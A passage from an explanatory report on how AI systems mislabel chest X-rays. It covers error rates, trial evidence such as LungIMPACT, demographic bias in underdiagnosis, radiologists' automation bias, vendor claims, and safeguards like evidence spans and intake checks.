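The more findings a labeller checks for, the more likely it is to make at least one error per patient. The CheXpert label set has 12 abnormalities. If a model has a specificity of 95% for each, and its errors are independent, 46% of normal X-rays will get at least one false label (1 − 0.95¹²). At 99% specificity, 11% will. The model would need a specificity of about 99.6% for every finding to reduce this to 5%.

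Errors on different labels are seldom independent. Several labels can describe the same shadow, so one misreading can put several false labels on the same patient. If the model always made the same errors on the five labels for white areas in the lung (lung opacity, edema, consolidation, pneumonia and atelectasis), and the two labels for the heart and central shadow also went wrong together, the 12 labels would act like seven independent ones. At 95% specificity per label, 30% of normal X-rays would then get at least one false label. If errors on all 12 labels always fell on the same X-rays, only 5% would.

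Correlation between errors does not change the average number of false labels. With 12 possible findings and 95% specificity for each, 1,000 normal X-rays get 600 false labels on average, whether these are spread across 460 patients or 50 patients get 12 each. Clustered errors affect fewer people, but they can be more convincing, because three false labels from one misreading look like three pieces of evidence.

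Even software that looks for a single type of disease produces many false positives when most of the people X-rayed are healthy. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compares three products with human first readers on X-rays from health check-ups. The products made between 65 and 147 false detections per 1,000 X-rays, while the first readers made two. All three products also found more of the suspected cancers than the first readers did.

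In LungIMPACT, the software covered nine categories of finding and disagreed with the radiologist's report on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). These disagreements include findings that only the radiologist reported. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays, found nothing to act on in 21,511 (81%) and recommended action on the other 4,994. The paper's abstract puts the number with something to act on at 6,750, but that figure appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

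### What a wrong label can lead to

The table lists plausible harms of acting on a wrong label, inferred from how doctors investigate and treat each condition.

| Finding | A false positive could lead to | A miss could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | A repeat X-ray or a CT scan; at worst, a needless chest drain | Delayed drainage |
| Lung nodule | A CT scan, then follow-up scans or a biopsy | A late cancer diagnosis |
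| Pleural effusion | An ultrasound scan; at worst, a needless attempt to drain fluid | A delay in finding the cause, such as heart failure, infection or cancer |
| Edema | Drugs that remove fluid, which can dehydrate the patient | Delayed treatment of heart failure |
| Pneumonia | Needless antibiotics, and a delay in finding the real cause of the symptoms | Delayed antibiotics |
| Misplaced tube | A repeat X-ray, needless repositioning or a delay in feeding | Liquid feed in a lung, or a lung without air |

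A false positive usually has to get past other checks before it leads to a needless procedure. A doctor examines the patient, and an ultrasound shows whether there is any fluid to drain. A miss gets no such checks, because nobody orders a test for an unreported finding. A missed pneumothorax is the most urgent example. Kale and Bajwa note that an untreated one can kill within hours. The model's confidence may not reveal the error either, since Qwen2.5-VL was nearly certain of its wrong answers on pneumothorax.

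Most rows of the table have little direct evidence of harm from labelling errors. The tests of vision-language models in earlier sections compared answers with reference labels and did not follow patients. For example, researchers have shown that models overlook misplaced feeding tubes, but not that a patient was hurt because a hospital relied on one of those models. The evidence is better for lung cancer, where LungIMPACT followed patients after their X-rays.

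In LungIMPACT, 558 patients had been diagnosed with lung cancer by the end of follow-up. The table groups them by whether the radiologist and the software had each classified the X-ray as normal.

| Radiologist's report | Software | Patients | Median days from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
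| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

Patients waited much longer when the radiologist's report was normal, even if the software had flagged the X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues argue that a CT scan during the 106 days might have caught some of the 53 cancers at an early stage.

The errors did not necessarily cause all of the documented delays. X-rays show only about four in five lung cancers, according to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a summary from the research centre that supported the trial, so some of the 33 cancers that both missed were probably not visible on the X-rays. The comparison was not part of the trial's original plan, and it does not show whether the patients who waited longer had worse outcomes. It probably undercounts misses, because follow-up ended in June 2025, only five months after the last X-rays, and some missed cancers would have been diagnosed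 later.

False positives for nodules can lead to a long series of tests. About a third of chest CT scans show a nodule, and more than 95% of nodules are benign, according to *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic*. If a false label sent 100 people for a CT scan, about 33 would have a nodule, and fewer than two of those nodules would be cancer. Some of the patients with benign nodules would need more scans to rule out cancer.

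A patient can be ill even when experts reject the software's label. On the disputed X-rays in LungIMPACT, experts rejected 5,783 of the software's 7,089 nodule labels. Of the rejected labels, 150 (2.6%) belonged to patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, compared with a cancer rate of 0.6% across the trial. The software may have been wrong to call something a nodule but right that the X-ray was abnormal, so counting all 5,783 labels as needless alarms would overstate the harm.

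### How many people have tests for each cancer found

The largest recent study of follow-up, *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, December 2026), reports that 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania ran detection software on 494,688 routine chest X-rays, whatever the reason for the examination. The software was a conventional product with the CE mark, meaning it meets European Union requirements, and not a general-purpose language model.

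Radiologists reviewed the X-rays, and an external panel also reviewed those the software had flagged. They selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up, about one in 115. Patients then had tests such as CT, PET (a scan that shows active tissue) or a biopsy. The tests found 209 previously unknown cancers, or 0.42 per 1,000 X-rays, but 95% of the follow-ups did not lead to a new cancer diagnosis.

The 4.9% yield is not the software's PPV, because people had already discarded the flags they thought were wrong. At the false-positive rates of the three products tested on health check-ups, 494,688 X-rays would produce between 32,000 and 73,000 false detections. The two studies X-rayed different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but sending every flagged patient for a CT scan would clearly lead to many more scans than having people review the flags first.

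The study gives weaker evidence that the patients benefited. Of the newly found lung cancers, 44.1% were at stages I to III, before the disease had spread to distant parts of the body, compared with 29.3% of cancers that doctors already knew about or had treated. The comparison is unfair because known cancers have had more time to spread. The study also had no comparison group of hospitals without the software, and radiologists might have found many of the 209 cancers on their own. The presenter, Daniel Kvak, is chief technology officer of Carebot, a Czech medical imaging AI company.

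A smaller randomised trial supports the claim that software increases detection. AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening* reports that radiologists found suspicious nodules in 31 of 5,238 people with the software and 13 of 5,238 without it, or one extra nodule for every 291 people. Some of the 18 extra nodules will have been benign. McNulty (2026), in *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis*, describes a pilot at six European hospitals that combined nodule detection software with a clinic that tracked each patient. Among flagged patients, 1.6% had early lung cancer.

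### The same error in different uses

When labels are used for triage, a wrong label makes some patients wait longer for their X-rays to be read. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, the model moves 13 to the front, so the seven patients it missed wait behind at most 13 extra X-rays. With Gemini 4 Argon's error rates, the model would miss only four patients but put about 165 X-rays ahead of theirs.

The harm from that wait depends on the condition. A delay could be dangerous with a pneumothorax, but reading order had almost no effect on cancer care in LungIMPACT, a trial that switched prioritisation on or off at random each day. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Nick Woznitza,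 the trial's principal investigator, told UCLH BRC that the delays came from everything after the report, such as CT appointments and clinic slots. Under those conditions, a label's accuracy could not change a patient's wait by much.

A miss is most dangerous when software reports an X-ray as normal and no radiologist reads it. RSNA describes a Danish study of 1,961 patients that estimated how many unremarkable X-rays software could safely report without a radiologist. The study's lead author, Louis Lind Plesner, says that such tools miss very few abnormal X-rays.

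Software that misses fewer cancers overall can still miss some that radiologists catch. In LungIMPACT, the software called the X-ray normal for 55 of the 558 patients with cancer, while the radiologists' reports were normal for 86. But radiologists had reported an abnormality in 22 of the 55, and a system that cleared X-rays without a radiologist would have sent those 22 patients home with a normal result.

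An error in a draft report reaches the patient's doctor only if the radiologist signs the report without correcting it. The error can then last for years, because radiologists compare new X-rays with old reports. A colleague might look for a falsely reported nodule on the next X-ray, or mistake a previously missed nodule for a new one.

**Research labelling.** Labels in a research dataset do not normally affect the care of the patients in it, because their doctors still have the original reports. Labelling errors do harm later, through conclusions drawn from the data or models trained on it. The number of positive labels can look about right even when most of them are wrong. In the 1,000 X-rays, the model labels 13 patients with a pneumothorax and the true number is 10. But a researcher who studied those 13 patients would have only three with the condition.

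### Who bears the errors

Errors do not affect all patients equally. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained image classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH dataset and all three combined. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels "No Finding". A patient wrongly labelled healthy may get no care, whereas one given the wrong disease label still sees a doctor who can correct it.

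On MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common in women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In the NIH data, by contrast, rates were highest in men and in patients over 80, but only 37 test X-rays from the over-80s had the "No Finding" label.

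The groups with the most underdiagnosis generally had the fewest false disease labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models were biased towards labelling these patients healthy, not just less accurate for them, because noise alone would have increased both kinds of error.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that a difference in prevalence could explain the underdiagnosis. In CheXpert, "No Finding" applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14% to 21% of women under 40. A model can learn that young patients are usually healthy. If it uses one cut-off for everyone, it will then call more sick young patients healthy, and fewer healthy ones sick, than it does for older patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern, so their argument rules out plain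 noise but not this explanation.

Bernhardt and colleagues' second objection is that the reference standard may be biased. If doctors overlook disease more often in one group, a model that copied their mistakes would look fair, and a model that correctly found the disease would look biased. They claim only that this kind of test cannot show whether the models are fair.

Being wrongly called healthy affects a patient the same way whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Adjusting the cut-off for each group can correct for differences in prevalence, but biased labels have to be replaced. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues have reservations about separate cut-offs because small groups give unreliable estimates, the number of combinations of groups grows quickly, and people's descriptions of their own race vary.

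The choice of measure can also reverse the result. Suppose we test a model on 1,000 younger patients, 200 of them ill, and 1,000 older patients, 700 of them ill.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients labelled "No Finding" | 60 of 200 (30%) | 105 of 700 (15%) |
| Healthy patients labelled "No Finding" | 640 of 800 | 180 of 300 |
| Chance that a patient labelled "No Finding" is ill | 60 of 700 (9%) | 105 of 285 (37%) |

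An ill younger patient is twice as likely to be overlooked as an ill older one, but a "No Finding" label is much less reliable for an older patient. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in their data, where the label was more reliable for women and younger patients.

Vision-language models show similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. CheXzero was more likely to label sick patients "No Finding" if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. On MIMIC-CXR, the rates of this error for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

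Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert X-rays that other radiologists had labelled from the images, which avoids the problem of labels taken from reports. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, pleural effusion and lung opacity, CheXzero was about as accurate as the three radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.917 to 0.938. But its miss rates differed more between patient groups than the radiologists' did.

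The size of these gaps is uncertain. About 5% of CheXpert images come from Black patients, so a test set of 666 X-rays with the same mix would include only about 36 from Black patients, and fewer with any one finding. The published P values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are far too small for a test set of that size and probably come from comparing repeated resamples of the same images. CheXzero also used one cut-off per finding for all patients, so Bernhardt and colleagues' point about prevalence still applies.

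Yang and colleagues showed that CheXzero's internal data reveal a patient's sex, age and, less reliably, race, which the radiologists could barely guess from an X-ray. The model could therefore use this information, but the result doesn't show that it does. Adding the patient's demographic details to the prompt narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "No Finding", but not for pneumonia.

Kale and Bajwa found no significant gap by sex or age in the open vision-language models they tested. Every group in their test set had the same number of X-rays with and without each of seven findings, and their test could reliably detect gaps of about five points. Their result suggests that differences in the mix of disease explain some of the gaps in other studies. It does not cover race or insurance, and hospitals do not see the same mix of disease in every group.

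What the prompt says about a patient can also influence models that read text. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that the diagnoses that vision-language models invent when they don't receive the X-ray vary with the patient's demographic details.

Demographic details can also affect a model's accuracy when nothing has failed. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. There were ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with a basic prompt, and none when the prompt told the models to reason step by step. The models were less accurate for Black patients in four of ten significant comparisons by race. An even spread over four groups would give two or three, so the evidence of a disadvantage for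 Black patients in particular is thin. The cases were difficult diagnostic puzzles from across radiology, and the effect on routine chest X-ray labels could be larger or smaller.

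## How radiologists respond to wrong labels and drafts

The usual response to model errors is to have a radiologist check the output. That works only if the radiologist overrules the model when it is wrong and accepts its suggestions when it is right. Researchers call accepting a wrong suggestion automation bias and ignoring a right one under-reliance. A hospital that tells its radiologists to distrust the software may reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance. The studies below are about people reading the X-ray image with a model's output beside it, not about people checking labels taken from reports.

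### Wrong results planted on purpose

Automation bias is hard to study with a real model, because the model's errors tend to fall on difficult X-rays that radiologists also get wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, avoided this problem by inventing the AI's results. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The analysis excludes a sixth radiologist, who guessed that the team was studying the readers' behaviour. Half the patients had lung cancer, confirmed by biopsy.

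The first session had no AI result. In the other three, "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each X-ray. The radiologists believed that this result came from a program with an AUC above 0.85, but a member of the team had chosen the results, and 12 of the 90 were deliberately wrong: four cancers marked normal and eight cancer-free X-rays marked abnormal. The team told the radiologists in one session that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the team would delete them. In the last session the results stayed on file and a box outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray marked abnormal.

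| Session | Missed, of the cancers wrongly marked normal | Sent for CT, of the clear X-rays wrongly marked abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Alone, the radiologists almost never missed these four cancers. When a wrong "Normal" appeared beside the image, they missed them between a fifth and a third of the time. When the result was right, they did better than they had alone. Four cases read by five radiologists make only 20 readings per session, so the gap between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to two or three readings.

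Bernstein and colleagues also conclude that presentation matters. Radiologists followed wrong "Abnormal" results a little less often when they expected the team to delete the results, perhaps because no record would then show that they had disagreed. The evidence that the boxes helped is weaker. Boxes appeared only on X-rays marked abnormal, so the four missed cancers never had one. The team suggests that the boxes saved the radiologists effort, which they could use on the other X-rays. But the box session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, so familiarity could explain the improvement equally well.

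Studies of mammography have found similar results. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older experiment in which detection software missed a cancer: 21% of the readers who used the software found it, compared with 46% of those who did not. In a 2023 study covered by RSNA, radiologists averaging more than 15 years' experience chose the correct category for 82% of mammograms when the supposed AI suggested it, and for 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were almost 80% and under 20%. The drops in the 2023 study are larger than the harm from wrong advice alone, because they are measured against accuracy with correct suggestions, which helped the readers.

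According to RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), 20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents read 120 chest X-rays alone and then again with either a high-accuracy or a low-accuracy program. They changed their minds more often with the high-accuracy program. This is sensible, but it means that a good model's errors may get less scrutiny than a poor one's.

Wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors when it points to evidence on the X-ray. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which AI advice came with either a local explanation, which marked an area of the X-ray, or a more general one. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* reports that when the advice was correct, doctors were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% accurate with general ones. They also accepted the advice faster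 when it marked an area. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped with both kinds of explanation.

### Weighing a probability against one's own reading

Studies that plant errors show how radiologists can respond to wrong output, but they don't measure the average effect of a real model. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists the probabilities produced by Irvin and colleagues' CheXpert image classifier. Each radiologist read some X-rays with the probabilities and some without, and some with the patient's clinical history and some without. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

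On the two broad categories in the main analysis, lung opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest, the classifier had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average and made them about 4% slower, but clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the classifier's probabilities, closing 18.3% of the gap. This improved some readings and made others worse, and the two effects cancelled out. Readings improved when the classifier was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They got worse when the classifier's probability was in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist had already been confident that nothing was there.

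Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the classifier's output too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated that output as an independent second opinion, although both opinions were based largely on the same X-ray.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the chance of a lung opacity at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Taken alone, the classifier's output favours an opacity by 4 to 1. Most of that evidence comes from the same hazy patch, so the output should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.5, which gives 60%. A radiologist who treats the output as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by 4 and arrives at 80%. One who also gives it half its proper weight multiplies by 2, because the weight applies to the logarithm of the odds, and arrives at 67%,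 which is still too high. If the output instead reflected something the radiologist had overlooked entirely, the factor of 4 would be right and 67% would be too low.

Radiologists who count the same evidence twice can do worse with the classifier than alone, but giving the classifier too little weight cannot by itself cause this, because their estimate still moves in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases are best left either to the radiologist alone or to the classifier alone. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argue for a similar division of roles in an editorial covered by Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025), where Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Rajpurkar also co-authored Agarwal's experiment, so the editorial is not independent support for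 it.

The experiment tested a 2019 classifier that gave only probabilities, so radiologists might combine a newer model's output with their own reading differently. They might also learn when to trust a model after months of daily use.

The effect of AI also varied widely between radiologists. A secondary analysis of data from the same experiment covered 140 of the radiologists, 324 patients and 15 findings. It measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the reference standard's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The change in error with AI ranged from an increase of 1.3 points for one radiologist to a decrease of 1.4 points for another. The average error without AI was between 6 and 14 points.

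Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit from AI. Their accuracy without AI did not predict this either when the researchers measured skill and benefit on different patients. Measuring both on the same patients would make weaker readers appear to gain most, because someone who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays will usually do better on the same set next time, with or without help.

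The classifier's accuracy mattered much more. Radiologists improved by 0.7 points when its probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, and got worse by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80, though only 371 judgements were in that group. A hospital therefore can't use seniority to choose who should work with the software.

### Why a miss is harder to catch than a false positive

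A false positive at least gives the radiologist a place to look. If a model wrongly labels an X-ray "pneumothorax", the radiologist can examine the edge of the lung and reject the label. If the model misses a finding, nothing directs the radiologist's attention to it. They still have to search the whole image, but the missing label gives them a reason to think the search can be short.

Reading times fit this account. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* covers a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI reduced the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. Reading time did not change for X-rays with findings, but it fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds for those on which the AI had found nothing, the group that would include any abnormal X-rays it had missed.

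Draft reports save more time on normal X-rays. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study in routine practice, the median time to produce a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds overall and from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. Much of the saving probably comes from less dictation. Twelve seconds is close to the unaided reading time in the other study, so radiologists may still have looked properly, but the times alone can't show whether they did.

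Curtis Langlotz of Stanford told Imaging Technology News for *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort the false detections from the true ones. False positives can also lead to under-reliance. Most labels for a rare finding are false, so a radiologist who has rejected eight pneumothorax labels in a row may also reject the ninth when it is correct.

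The experiments do not show that radiologists correct false positives more easily than false negatives. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, radiologists went along with a wrong "Abnormal" at least 80% of the time and with a wrong "Normal" at most a third of the time. But they would have sent half of the patients wrongly labelled "Abnormal" for CT anyway, and ordering a scan is a cautious response to doubt. In the analysis of 140 radiologists, probabilities that were too high made readings worse, while probabilities that were too low by a similar amount mostly did not.

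In both experiments, however, radiologists had to give an answer about every X-ray or every finding, so they had to consider whether an abnormality was present even if the AI result was negative. A draft report does not require this. If it leaves out a nodule, nothing in the draft prompts the radiologist to consider one.

### What drafts do for speed and accuracy

A draft saves radiologists time because they have less to write. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports a small reader test of an NVIDIA model. Labels alone saved almost no time, because the radiologists still had to find and describe each finding, but the model's full written reasoning saved a substantial amount. It also alerted one reader to a windpipe pushed to the right, which the reader had overlooked. A questionnaire asked the radiologists whether the AI had biased them towards wrong conclusions,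 but their answers are weak evidence because someone who accepts a wrong suggestion without noticing will answer no.

A larger test used AIRead, the model that did best in the Seoul comparison. Five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without its drafts, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*. With the drafts, average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and sensitivity rose for several findings, including a widened central shadow (from 84.3% to 90.8%). The study's corresponding author works for AIRead's developer, according to the systematic review.

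Conventional detection software had already been shown to raise readers' sensitivity. *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* (Morton, 2022) describes a test at Massachusetts General Hospital in which sensitivity rose from 79.2% to 96.5% for pneumothorax and from 56.7% to 62.9% for nodules, with no loss of specificity. Even with the software, readers missed more than a third of the nodules.

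Junior radiologists may benefit most from a draft. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a prospective study in which two junior radiologists reported on each patient separately. One edited a draft from the Janus-Pro-CXR model and the other wrote the report unaided. A senior radiologist revised and finalised the reports before anyone used them. The edited drafts scored higher than the unaided reports for quality (4.36 against 4.12) and agreement (4.30 against 4.14). Their quality scores also varied less (a standard deviation of 0.50 against 0.80), which suggests that the drafts mainly prevented very poor reports.

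In the preprint *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), at least three experts preferred the edited AI draft to the unaided report for 52.7% of patients. When an unedited AI report was compared with a radiologist's, at least three experts preferred the AI report for 30%. Some reports can get worse even when the average improves, so neither figure rules out new errors.

Other studies rate unedited drafts. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated each report and found critical errors in 4.6% of drafts by the MAIRA-X model and 3.0% of radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, includes a comparison based on 8,580 ratings of each kind of chest X-ray report.

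| | AI drafts | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| False-positive findings | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Missed findings | 18.5% | 17.8% |

(The count printed beside the 11.3% works out to 17.8%, so either the count or the percentage is wrong.) Studies like these measure how many errors reach the radiologist, but they cannot show how many the radiologist would remove, or whether a finding missing from the draft would lead the radiologist to leave it out too.

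### Company figures from Harrison.ai and Aidoc

Two companies published results for their drafting tools in late November 2026. Both tools are still investigational, and the results come from the companies themselves.

Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports that showing radiologists a draft reduced reporting time by 49% (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%) in a pilot reader study. It also reports that, in a separate internal validation covering 14 findings that call for action, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

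The 63% measures how many of the findings radiologists missed were in the drafts. It doesn't measure how many of those findings radiologists would catch when using the drafts, or how many findings the drafts omitted. Suppose 100 X-rays each show one important finding, and a radiologist working alone finds 90. The draft contains about six of the other 10, so the radiologist could gain up to six. But the draft will also omit some of the 90, say 20. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, a wrong "Normal" raised the miss rate by 18 to 30 percentage points. If an omission in a draft had the same effect, the radiologist would miss four to six of those 20, and the net gain would be at most two findings. If the draft omitted only five of the 90, the radiologist would lose about one and keep most of the gain.

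Some drafts from Harrison.Rad 1, an earlier Harrison.ai model, left errors for radiologists to correct. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, evaluators in a challenge run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology rated 65.4% of the model's drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. In a separate study, 5.7% of the model's output contained invented content, the lowest rate of any model tested.

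Aidoc (2026) describes First Read as AI that analyses chest X-rays and generates preliminary report text. The company's evidence that First Read reduces errors is a preliminary peer-review study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, reported in *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Specialist radiologists graded the finished reports without knowing which had started from a draft.

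| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |

For chest X-rays, that is a 31% relative reduction, or 15 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 reports. The study is closer to practice than the Harrison.ai validation because it graded the reports radiologists wrote after using the draft. First Read may not have caused the difference, though, because the radiologists who used it could have been more skilled or used it on easier examinations.

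Peer review is also poor at detecting the errors that drafts are most likely to introduce. A reviewer who reads a finished report next to the image is judging a suggestion, much as the radiologist judged the draft. If the draft omitted a faint nodule and the radiologist missed it, the reviewer may miss it too, and the report will count as correct.

Aidoc's error rates also show only the net effect of the drafts. A fall from 4.8% to 3.3% could mean that drafts prevented 15 errors per 1,000 reports and caused none, or that they prevented 30 and caused 15. Counting prevented and caused errors separately requires the same radiologist to read the same X-rays with and without the draft, with enough time between readings to forget them, and a reference standard such as a same-day CT scan. The new errors are those on X-rays that the radiologist read correctly alone but incorrectly with the draft.

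## Safeguards that catch or prevent wrong labels

Radiologists accept wrong suggestions often enough that errors are worth removing before radiologists see them. Software can do this at several points between the arrival of the X-ray and the signing of the report. Most checks examine what the model wrote, so they work best against false positives. To catch a missed finding, the software has to analyse the image again, accept a finding that only a minority of models reported, or pass doubtful findings to a person.

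| Safeguard | Effect on false positives | Effect on misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality check | Fewer, if a bad image caused them | Fewer, if a bad image caused them | Repeat X-rays and delays |
| Evidence spans (report labelling) | Fewer | None | Very little |
| Voting, most models must agree | Fewer | Often more | One run per vote |
| Voting, any one model is enough | More | Fewer | One run per vote, and more false alarms |
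| Flagging long answers | Fewer | Little or none | A person's time |
| Abstention | Fewer, if the model was unsure | Fewer, if the model was unsure | A radiologist's time |
| Checking the report's text | Fewer, if the text contradicts itself | Fewer, if the finding appears elsewhere in the report | Under one US cent per report |
| Checking the report against the image | Fewer | Fewer | Time spent on false flags |

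### Checking the image at intake

An image labeller returns an answer for any file it receives. A classifier with 14 outputs will score a knee X-ray for pneumonia, and GPT-5 wrote a normal chest report when Asadi and colleagues attached no image. Checking files before labelling can prevent these errors. Ordinary software can confirm that a file arrived and that its resolution is high enough, but recognising a side view or a cropped lung usually takes a trained network. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools that combines traditional and AI methods, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries.

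Out-of-distribution detection, a related check, looks for X-rays unlike those the model was trained on. Shi (2025) combines it with abstention in AT-CXR, a triage agent for chest X-rays. AT-CXR has two versions, so a hospital can choose to handle more X-rays or make fewer errors.

Intake checks prevent only errors caused by poor images. Qwen2.5-VL missed every pneumothorax in Kale and Bajwa's test, even on full-size X-rays. Strict checks could also disadvantage the sickest patients, because their X-rays are taken in bed with a portable machine and are often of poorer quality. Sending a rejected image straight to a radiologist is safer than leaving it in the ordinary queue until someone repeats the X-ray.

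### Evidence spans in report labelling

An evidence span is the exact words of a report that support a label. If the model has to copy them out, a program can search the report for the quotation, and a person can check the label in seconds. In the invented report about bibasilar opacities, the span for pneumothorax would be "No pneumothorax". If the model also labelled consolidation as present and quoted "dense consolidation on the left", the search would not find that quotation in the report.

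To build ChestPheNoT's training data, Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B propose phrases to support each of CheXbert's labels, and a program discarded any phrase that did not appear word for word in the report. When ChestPheNoT labels a report, the program searches the report for the quotations from the runs that agreed in the five-run vote. It expands each match to the whole sentence and discards any quotation it cannot find. If it finds none, it keeps the finding but marks its evidence as missing.

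On the MIMIC-CXR reports, 99.9% of ChestPheNoT's raw quotations matched the report text exactly. The NIH reports have masked personal details and unusual spacing around punctuation, so an exact search often failed on quotations that were essentially correct. After allowing for these differences, the program could locate more than 99% of the final spans.

A quotation can appear in the report without supporting the label, so Yu and colleagues also measured "auditable F1" on the 200 NIH reports. A finding counts only if its state is correct, its quotation is in the report, and another LLM, GPT-4.1, judges that the quotation supports the label. GPT-4.1 received the label, state and quotation, but not the rest of the report.

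| State | Quotations GPT-4.1 accepted | Sensitivity | PPV | Auditable F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89% | 81.1% | 84.2% | 82.6 |
| Negative | 96% | 27.1% | 89.7% | 41.6 |
| Uncertain | 42% | 12.5% | 33.7% | 18.2 |
| Average | | | | 47.5 |

The average of 47.5 combines three very different results. For positive findings, the evidence test lowered the score by almost nothing, since ChestPheNoT's ordinary F1 on these reports was 84.6.

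The model's quotations for negative findings were nearly always good, but it recorded only about a quarter of the findings that the reports ruled out. One possible reason is that a general phrase such as "the lungs are clear" rules out several findings without naming them. These omissions do little harm in a yes-or-no dataset, where a blank is treated as negative anyway.

The people who labelled the reports for the reference standard counted "stable" as uncertain, but Yu and colleagues' prompt instructed GPT-4.1 not to treat such wording as evidence of uncertainty. Most of the quotations ChestPheNoT gave for uncertain findings used such wording, so its label could match the reference and still fail the evidence test. It also missed many uncertain findings, and changing the evidence test would not fix that.

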